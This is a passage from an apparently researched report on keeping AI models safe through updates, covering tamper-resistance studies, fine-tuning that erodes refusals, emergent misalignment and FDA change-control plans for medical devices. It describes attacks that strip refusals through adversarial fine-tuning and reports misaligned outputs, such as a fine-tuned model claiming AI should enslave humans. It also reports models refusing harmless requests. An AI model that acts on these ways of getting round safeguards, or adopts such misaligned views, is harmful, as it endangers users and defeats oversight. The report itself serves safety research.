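The defences so far train a model to withhold or suppress things it has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues instead kept the material out of the training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8 to 9 percent of all documents. They then tested the models with questions on biology that is related to such threats but harmless in itself.

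The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. When the test hid the answer options, they did no better than chance on the threat-related questions. The team then fine-tuned them on scientific text about the missing subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with conventional defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text also failed to give them the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

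The attack was long, but the search was narrow, with only four runs at a single learning rate. Two runs adjusted all the weights and two used LoRA. By comparison, TamperBench made 40 attempts for each pair of model and modification. The budget was also modest, since each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per GPU-hour.

Filtering limits only what the model itself knows. If someone pasted a relevant scientific abstract into the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this at first, but no defence or combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Showing that a model lacks certain knowledge therefore doesn't show that it can't help cause harm, at least when attackers can find the relevant documents.

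Filtering training data also can't protect every kind of safeguard. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests. A model can be useful without knowing virology, but hardly without understanding what it means to comply with a request.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second safeguard to data filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to about a billion parameters on text from which they had removed medical documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker had to fine-tune the model on before it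 predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

For the largest model, undoing the safeguard took 0.10 million tokens with filtering alone and 2.09 million with the combination. Filtering followed by unlearning after training raised the figure to only 0.15 million. The combination's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model to about 20 times in the largest. The combination made the model only slightly worse on general text, but somewhat worse at biology, the field closest to medicine.

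The model had trained on roughly 20 billion tokens. Even with the twentyfold increase, an attacker could, by this measure, undo the suppression with only about 0.01 percent as much text.

Filtering alone gave way after 0.10 million tokens here, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million. The experiments used different models and subjects, and they also measured the attack's success differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text of the same kind that the attacker trained on, so the model could improve by picking up vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested its models with questions. Glarou and Jaggi also gave the attacker the best learning rate and schedule they could find for each model. Each figure therefore applies only to the specification and method of attack used in its own experiment.

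### Can missing knowledge certify resistance?

Even if filtering leaves no information about the dangerous material in a model's weights, an attacker may not need a long time to teach the model that material. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, so the absence of that information can't serve as a certificate.

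Information here means mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help predict another. The argument relies on the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same model. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, gives the same answers with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But a small step of ordinary training changes the product ab at a rate proportional to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second version learns about fifty times as fast.

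Rewriting the weights like this leaves the mutual information unchanged. A certificate based only on mutual information must therefore give the same guarantee for the slow version and the fast one, so its guarantee can be no stronger than the one that holds for the fastest version, and that may be very weak. Rosati and colleagues describe a model whose last layer multiplies everything by zero, so its output is always the same and reveals nothing about the correct answer. The useful features below that layer are intact, however, and in one special case a single training step restores the model's ability.

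The researchers then re-tested two of the models from *Deep Ignorance* by fine-tuning them on the threat-related biology benchmark for 293 steps. The filtered model reached 58.5 percent accuracy on its training questions, and the unfiltered one reached 68.9 percent. After the researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its answers, it reached 69.3 percent. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in the same way could slow its learning, so that it took 225 steps to reach 60 percent, compared with 150 for the original filtered model.

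Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights were written. Their experiment is too small to show this, with three runs per condition and 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model reached 54 percent and the unfiltered model 60, but results varied too much between runs to tell whether filtering kept some advantage. An attacker might also be able to speed up the unfiltered model, which would restore the gap.

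A claim about a range of updates depends on how quickly an attacker can teach the filtered model, not on the gap between the two models. A small amount of preparation, which the original four runs didn't include, cut the time to reach 60 percent from 150 steps to 125. The gain is modest, but nobody knew about it when the first results came out. The proof is the more lasting contribution because it rules out a whole type of certificate. A valid certificate would have to limit what training can do to the weights, as the calculations of reachable sets try to do.

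### A developer attacks its own model before release

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, and published the results of an attempt to make it as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) define the attacker as someone with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker can't train a comparable model from scratch.

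The team first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities. A promise that gpt-oss would keep refusing after modifications within this budget would therefore have been false, and OpenAI didn't make one. It claimed instead that even the most harmful modifications this attacker could make would leave the model's abilities below the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls High. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

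The team used as its baseline o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. After further training on biology and web browsing, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models performed about equally on average.

Training barely helped in cybersecurity. The model scored below o3 on security puzzles, and in simulated networks it completed no tasks without hints. The team tried several other ways to improve its performance, but none added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which training on security problems didn't fix.

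OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed this work and agreed that the model hadn't reached High in either field. The card says that testing should cover a "reasonable range" of the ways someone could modify the model, which leaves the developer to decide what U contains.

This search was narrower than TamperBench's but deeper. It applied OpenAI's own training methods, which few outsiders could match, to one model. Wallace and colleagues note that a well-funded attacker might still do better, since their training data were limited, their agents used simple tools, and they didn't try further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also started from a near-final checkpoint with abilities similar to those of the released model, so strictly speaking their evidence concerns updates to a slightly different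 model.

They also claimed that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could already do in biology. The comparison was cautious, because they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other models. But they warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability without any one of them looking like a big step.

The study's result on filtering is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, although the two seem to conflict. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, and the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which hadn't had this reduction. A model can still learn the subject from half of the material, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it in *Deep Ignorance*.

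In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls such tests a necessary step. It also recommends that developers consider many other changes, including merging models, compressing them and training new models on their outputs. TamperBench's nine kinds of modification include none of these.

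OpenAI's result also depends on when the tests were run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that by July 2026 the company was treating all three models in its new family as High in both biology and cybersecurity. An attacker with access to stronger models can use them to write training data or build better tools, so a million dollars probably buys a more dangerous version of gpt-oss now than it did in 2025. People can now make a wider range of models from the same released weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), written after that company released two open models, notes that release is irreversible. OpenAI therefore can't take gpt-oss back if a later search succeeds where its own failed.

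## Experiments with ordinary fine-tuning and continual learning

Most people fine-tune a model for benign reasons, such as getting it to write better code, answer customers in another language or follow a house style, and their training data contain nothing harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that such updates can still weaken a model's refusals.

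"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat after fine-tuning them for one pass over ordinary instruction datasets. The models answered 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After training on the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful score, rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the share further. Adding safety examples to Alpaca reduced it, but the best mixture still left GPT-3.5 Turbo at 19.7 percent.

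Both models are now old. Experiments on newer ones find the same problem, but its size varies enormously.

### The loss depends on the model, the data and the language

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data. The average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data and stayed the same in the other.

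Training on mathematics caused drops of at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions caused drops of 26 to 44 points. After training on code, Qwen3-4B dropped only 0.3 points, but Llama-3.2-3B fell from 78.1 to 13.6 percent. With a tolerance of ten points, 11 of the 16 updates would have failed. Seth and colleagues conclude that developers should measure each model they deploy instead of judging by the subject of the training data. They ran each combination of model and training data only once, so small differences mean little.

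The language of the fine-tuning data matters too. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated the same 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages and trained six small models on them. They tested 357 models, counting repeats and variations. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B in English barely changed how often it complied with harmful English requests, but after fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before.

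Fine-tuning can affect a model's behavior in a language that doesn't appear in the training data. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic judge flagged 17.9 percent of the model's answers to harmful Korean requests, up from 5.2 percent before fine-tuning. The researchers detected no change in English. When they trained the model without any Korean examples, the Korean rate still rose to about 18 percent.

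Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and reports fewer safety violations in seven of the medical models, which is no better than chance.

### How a broken model can pass

Developers normally pick the training settings that work best for their task, but many safety studies use arbitrary ones. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose tasks with checkable answers, measure accuracy, and judge safety at the settings a developer would use.

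The experiments covered four models fine-tuned on five datasets, with four LoRA settings each, and measured harmfulness and accuracy after each of five passes over the data. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell, while accuracy was usually highest at the end. A study that stops after one pass may therefore overstate the harm in the model a developer would ship. On average, both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began.

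Two of the datasets required answers of a single letter or word, and some models trained on them answered safety questions the same way. The automatic judge, Llama Guard, classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, and it flagged 48.7 percent of answers from one version of Qwen3-4B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute such scores to a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety.

A more accurate judge would create the opposite problem. It would pass a model that replied "C" to everything, because that answer contains no harmful instructions. Hawkins and colleagues found a possible case of this in their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning but also with fewer harmless ones. If a later update restored such a model's ability to answer, harmful answers could return too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity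 of the answers alongside their safety, and rewriting safety questions in the format of the new task.

Safety measurements can disagree even when the model's answers make sense. Three native Korean speakers who didn't know which model had written each answer confirmed the rise that Nikkumbh and colleagues had found, but at only about 40 to 75 percent of the size the judge measured. The judge also flagged the model's answers to harmless requests more often than before. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, it was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

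General tests can also miss the harm that matters for a particular use. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, it still refused 87.5 percent of general harmful requests, down from 91.5 percent. But in tests of fair lending, the share of answers that used protected characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent.

### Narrow training data, broad changes

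In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws, also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes it.

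The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of about 20 percent on eight questions that the original team selected after seeing results, but 6 percent on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports higher rates for models deliberately misaligned with other datasets. Models trained on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 percent of prompts outside the training subject.

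These datasets are harmful. Harmless data can also cause emergent misalignment, but to a much smaller extent, according to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). A well-meaning developer is more likely to cause it by accidentally training on bad data, such as thousands of code samples that nobody has checked for security flaws.

### Why small updates can have large effects

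Fine-tuning optimizes a model's fit to the new examples and, unless the developer adds a constraint, does not control how its behavior changes on other inputs. Suppose a model has two weights, s and t, that both start at 0. Its score on coding questions is s + t, and its score on all other questions is s. The developer trains it only on coding questions until the coding score reaches 1. Each gradient step changes s and t equally, so both end at 0.5, and the score on other questions rises from 0 to 0.5 as well.

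Setting t to 1 and leaving s unchanged would have fitted the coding examples just as well, with no side effect. But that change has a norm of 1, compared with about 0.71 for the one found by training. A limit of 0.8 on the norm would therefore allow the update with the side effect and forbid the one without it.

Real networks are far more complicated, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for their broad generalisation as contested. It also notes that earlier researchers had produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 LoRA. Proving that an update has low rank therefore can't rule out emergent misalignment, because 1 is the lowest rank any change can have.

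An update's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. Nikkumbh and colleagues replaced their fine-tune with two random changes, each as large as the real one in every part of the network. These moved the Korean flagged rate by +0.3 and −0.3 points, while the real update raised it by 14.1 points. Testing randomly chosen weights near a model, as Scrivens did with GPT-2, may reveal little about what training will do, because training follows directions that random sampling almost never finds.

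The number of fine-tuning examples doesn't reliably indicate how much an update will damage safety either. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 100 harmless examples could disrupt the mechanism that makes a model refuse a request it recognizes as harmful, while only mildly reducing general ability. LoRA reduced the early damage, but this protection weakened with more training data.

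A provider also can't rely on inspecting the examples. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then used it to generate sequences of numbers. Fine-tuning on these sequences could cause misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and left only numbers that a reader would not object to.

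### Where emergent misalignment is weak or absent

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication so far, on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times.

GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both runs, and three others did so in one. The effect was generally stronger in larger models, and only models above 200 billion parameters showed it consistently. A developer therefore can't test a small model and assume a larger version will be equally safe.

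The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found a checkpoint with at least 90 percent of the task learned and no statistically significant misalignment. They couldn't stop GPT-4o's training early because OpenAI's service doesn't provide the necessary checkpoints, so they cut its learning rate to 3 percent of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

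Misalignment was harder to avoid when fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which misaligned all 12 models tested. No checkpoint stayed aligned while keeping 90 percent of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that reckless advice about patients is too similar to the harms their benchmark measures for training to separate the two.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends strongly on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that existing demonstrations may overstate its robustness. A model that passes a test after a repair may still be misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three mitigations that reduced misalignment but also made some of it appear only with particular prompts, including harmless ones.

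Early stopping is useful, but a developer has to test the checkpoints from each run to know where to stop. It gives no guarantee about a run that hasn't happened yet.

### What happens over several updates

The effects of successive updates don't simply add up. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks (writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions) in all six orders, using 5,000 examples per task. After each stage, they measured how often the model complied with 240 harmful requests.

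Every sequence ended with a less safe model. On average, harmful compliance rose from 5.8 to 33.5 percent for Llama and from 52.1 to 68.7 percent for Mistral. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 percent, depending only on the order.

The same update could raise or lower harmful compliance, depending on which updates came before it. Fine-tuning Llama on code raised its harmful compliance rate by 24.6 points when code came first, but lowered it by 14.2 points when code came last, after summarisation and then science questions. Testing the code update on January's model would therefore be weak evidence of its effect in June if other updates came in between.

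These figures come from one run per order, scored by automatic judges. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with different random seeds, and the results varied much less than they did between orders, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### Constraints without proofs

Several methods try to protect safety by limiting what fine-tuning can change. Safe LoRA, for example, uses the difference V between a model's weights before and after safety training. For each weight matrix, it calculates P = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the norm of V. It then replaces the LoRA update ΔW with PΔW if the two point in sufficiently different directions.

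The method's "projection" doesn't move the model into a region that anyone has shown to be safe. If V were a single number v, for example, P would equal |v|, so applying P would only rescale the update, with no fixed limit on the size of the result.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Safe LoRA's effect on accuracy varied. With Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, the most accurate Safe LoRA version cut harmful answers from 6.9 to 3.2 percent and lost less than a point of accuracy. The safest version cut them to 2.5 percent but lost almost 19 points. On science questions, the most accurate Safe LoRA version was less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA. With Qwen3-4B on mathematics, Safe LoRA improved both accuracy and safety.

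In the sequential experiments, Safe LoRA cut Llama's compliance with harmful requests from 38.3 to 20.3 percent, but raised its refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous from 11.1 to 43.7 percent. The same setting made Mistral slightly more compliant with harmful requests. A stricter setting returned Mistral's compliance to about its original level in the one task order tested. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't measure how well either model still did its new tasks.

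Another method, SaLoRA, is designed to preserve the model's internal activity on safety prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the original tests of SaLoRA and Safe LoRA used different layers, training settings, harmful questions and judges. The published scores therefore don't show which method works better.

Replay, which mixes stored examples into later training, can protect refusals too. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several continual-learning methods after a single task. The best was DER, which trains the updated model to match the original model's outputs on the stored examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared DER with training directly on approved answers to the same 500 stored prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Their averages over three of the task orders were:

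| Method | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Training on approved answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching original outputs (DER) | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
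| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The harmless requests in the table were chosen to sound dangerous, so these refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. Matching the original outputs mostly preserved the original behaviour, including Mistral's answers to harmful requests and Llama's refusals of harmless ones. Training on approved answers made Mistral much safer, but it also refused far more harmless requests. Scores on the three new tasks were similar under all the replay methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the extra refusals.

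SafeGrad adjusts training steps that conflict with safety examples. In Nikkumbh and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the Korean rise from 12.7 to 4.4 points. Adding a few dozen of the original model's refusals to the training data, with five copies of each, worked better, but the model then refused more harmless requests.

Seth and colleagues report stronger results for a method they label SafeGrad/Vaccine. Llama-3.1-8B refused 80.3 percent of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After training on legal data, it refused 93.6 percent with the method and 51.9 percent without it. The protected model's score on a law test also improved. But seven other methods that constrain training barely beat ordinary fine-tuning and failed to transfer between model families.

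*SafeGene* (2026) adds a reusable safety adapter after fine-tuning. On average across five model families, attacks succeeded 32.2 percent of the time on the original models, 39.9 percent after fine-tuning and 28.4 percent with the adapter, with almost no change in task accuracy. The developer of a new model would still have to test it with the adapter, because its attack success rate could be higher than this average.

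### From tested updates to untested ones

A provider without a proof can still estimate how often updates fail. Suppose a fine-tuning provider picks 60 jobs at random from those its customers submitted last year and runs each on the current model. If all 60 resulting models pass the safety test, the rule for clean tests gives 95 percent confidence that at most about 4.9 percent of last year's jobs would produce a failing model. If one of the 60 had failed, the limit would be about 7.7 percent.

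Even when the failure rate per update is low, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of updates. If each of twelve monthly patches has a 4.9 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails during the year is about 45 percent. Showing that this yearly chance is no more than 5 percent takes about 700 trials without a failure.

Patches applied in sequence aren't independent, however, because the effect of each depends on those before it. The provider could instead treat a whole year as one trial. It would run 60 randomly drawn sequences of twelve patches and test the model after each patch. If the model passed every test, the provider could conclude that at most 4.9 percent of such years would include a failure, without assuming anything about how the patches interact. This takes 720 fine-tuning runs, about as many as before.

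All these limits apply only to the population that the provider sampled. Suppose 99 percent of last year's jobs involved mathematics and 1 percent involved code. Suppose also that every mathematics job passes and every code job fails, roughly as Seth and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-3B would suggest with a ten-point tolerance. A random sample of 60 jobs then has a 55 percent chance of containing no code jobs. In that case, the provider would see no failures and correctly report a failure rate below 4.9 percent, since the true rate is 1 percent. If half of next year's jobs involve code, the failure rate will be 50 percent, even though the reported limit was correct for last year's jobs.

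If the provider can list the kinds of jobs in advance, it can sample each kind separately. With five kinds, if it ran 90 trials of each and saw no failures, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence overall that every kind fails at most 5 percent of the time. That limit would still hold if the proportions changed, as long as the jobs within each kind stayed similar, but it would not apply to any kind the provider had not sampled.

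A new base model, a different learning rate or a changed system prompt can also create a new population. Statistical certificates for models that judge harmful text have the same limit. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* does not cover changes to the prompts, the system prompt or the model whose answers the judge assesses.

The experiments above can't supply such a limit for ordinary fine-tuning, because the researchers chose the models and datasets instead of drawing them at random. Hawkins and colleagues' 357 models include many repeats with the same data and a different random seed, so they represent far fewer than 357 independent choices of update. Collecting public models doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started with about 2,700 public derivatives of four models, but selected well-documented ones to study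 and says they aren't a uniform random sample.

The hate-speech provider could train a patch on each past month's posts and test the patched model. Sixty trials would need five years of data, and they would count for fewer than 60 independent draws because neighbouring months share much of their slang. The findings also wouldn't cover a June unlike any of the sampled months.

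## How regulators approve planned changes in advance

In January, the hate-speech provider can agree with a client or a regulator on what kind of patch it will make in June and what test the patch must pass before anyone uses it, even though it can't test the patch yet. US medical device makers already do this with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device.

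FDA used to approve only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. A maker that retrained its model generally had to apply again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2019, FDA proposed approving planned changes in advance, and the first plans for such changes appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

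### What a plan contains

FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts of a plan from the 2024 version. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends and the performance expected from each. The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

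For the hate-speech classifier, the description might allow monthly retraining of the same network on newly labelled posts, with the same labels and cut-off. The protocol might require an error rate of at most 5 percent on 10,000 fresh posts, and an increase of no more than one percentage point in any dialect since January. The impact assessment might include the risk that users report some groups' posts more than others', with the dialect test as the safeguard.

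When FDA approves a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), it approves a procedure for updating the model. FDA must be satisfied about every modification in the plan, but some models the retraining could produce may still be unacceptable. The claim is that such a model is unlikely to pass the plan's test. The maker therefore has to build and test each updated model to find out whether it may release it, whereas a certificate for a region of weights establishes before training that any model in that region is acceptable.

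A change is covered if the description includes it and the maker follows the protocol. If the retrained model misses a pass mark, the maker can't release it under the plan. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA could seek to seize it or get a court order. The maker may leave the plan unused or file an ordinary application instead. Under the August 2025 guidance, most changes to the plan itself need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*), so a maker can't widen the range on its own.

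Plans can cover both automatic updates and updates that people review. The FDA recommends that makers tell users that a device has a plan and, after an update, explain what changed, which data they used and how well the device now performs.

Most AI devices still have no plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 devices from 2024 and found plans for 28 of them, or 17 percent. Fifteen of those 28 were in radiology. These figures don't show how many updates makers released under the plans or how many updates failed their tests.

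### One device and its first update

Fibresolve has the narrow task of analysing chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes this type of device as a source of additional information for referring patients, used as part of a wider diagnostic assessment.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under the device's plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes the device. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath), and combines the two networks' results. If any of those three is missing, the device uses version 1.

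The protocol required the update to meet the same two minimum standards as the original device. Sensitivity, the share of IPF patients that the device identifies, had to be above 30 percent. Specificity, the share of other patients that it correctly rules out, had to be above 80 percent. The update also had to be "non-inferior", meaning that the data had to rule out a loss of more than 10 points on either measure. The results for 300 patients were:

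| Measure | Minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed all four tests. It correctly classified three more of the 83 patients with IPF than version 1 did, and three more of the 217 without it. The study therefore shows that the update is not much worse than version 1, but not that it is better. The evidence is weaker for the 137 patients whose scans had the quality the device is meant for. Specificity in that group was 84.5 percent, but the confidence interval, from 76.0 to 90.4, is too wide to show by itself that the true figure exceeds 80.

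Other updates would fall outside the plan. The published account does not cover a version that looks for lung cancer. A version that replaced the doctor's assessment would change the device's intended use, which normally requires a new application. A version with the permitted design but a sensitivity of 25 percent would fail the protocol.

It isn't clear when FDA approved this plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that it came with the device's original authorisation. But FDA (2025) lists a later application called "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", cleared on 7 November 2025, and FDA wrote in its letter for that application that the decision included review of the plan. The date matters because if version 2 already existed when FDA reviewed the plan, the company may have known the results of the update it was describing.

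The published account also doesn't make clear which earlier version a third version would have to outperform. It describes the framework as a comparison with the originally authorised version, but the protocol as a comparison of subgroups with "the prior version". These are the same model for version 2 but would be different models for version 3, and over many updates the choice makes a large difference.

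### How small losses and lucky passes add up

Small losses add up when a maker compares each version only with the one before. If each update may be 2 points worse than the last version, the tenth can be 20 points worse than the original. Drug researchers face the same problem when they compare each new drug with the latest one approved, and they call it bio-creep.

Version 1 of Fibresolve finds 41 of every 100 IPF patients. If each update only had to come within Fibresolve's 10-point margin of the previous version, version 2 could find as few as 31, version 3 as few as 21, and later versions even fewer. The fixed minimum of 30 percent would block version 3.

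An unacceptable update can also pass by luck, because every test uses a limited sample. If each unacceptable update has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty independent ones passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. This risk remains even if the maker compares every update with the same original model.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied both problems for devices that update under a preapproved protocol. They consider the risk greater than for drugs because software is quick and easy to change. Their basic rule accepts an update if it improves at least one measure and worsens no other by more than a margin ε. A series of updates that each pass this rule can still make every measure worse.

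Suppose a device starts with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity, and ε is 5 points. An update that lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25 is acceptable, and leaves them at 77.5 and 81.25 percent. The next update raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5, which leaves both at 78.75 percent. Each update is acceptable compared with the previous version, but the device is now worse on both measures than it was originally.

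Feng and colleagues simulated a maker that proposes updates in this pattern, along with several other kinds of maker, and ran each simulation 50 times. The table shows sensitivity under five approval rules. The first two result columns are for the model in use at the end, and the last is the average over the whole period.

| Approval rule | Updates slowly get worse (final) | Updates improve, then alternately worsen and improve (final) | Updates trained on growing data (average) |
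|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Uninformative | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with a shared error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, the rule that compared each update only with the latest version let through about nine updates, which together lowered sensitivity by 7 points and specificity by nearly as much. Under the other rules that tested updates, losses were no more than about a point.

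### What the remedies cost

Comparing every update with the original model limits the total loss to one margin, but it doesn't protect later improvements. In the second simulation, the models improved by about 10 points and then began to fluctuate. By then the original was so much worse than the model in use that almost any update could outperform it. This rule approved about 42 updates, some of which made the device considerably worse.

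US law includes a rule to stop one company's updates from lowering the standard for others. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a predetermined change control plan, the company seeking clearance must compare its new device with the version that preceded any changes made under the plan. An updated version can serve as the standard only after FDA has cleared it in a new application.

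Feng and colleagues' stronger remedy requires an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, so it can't fall more than one margin below the best of them on any measure. The tests run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure, which keeps the risk of a wrong approval from growing with the number of versions. An unacceptable update can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail. If the chance of that is 5 percent, the chance of a wrong approval across the whole series is at most 5 percent.

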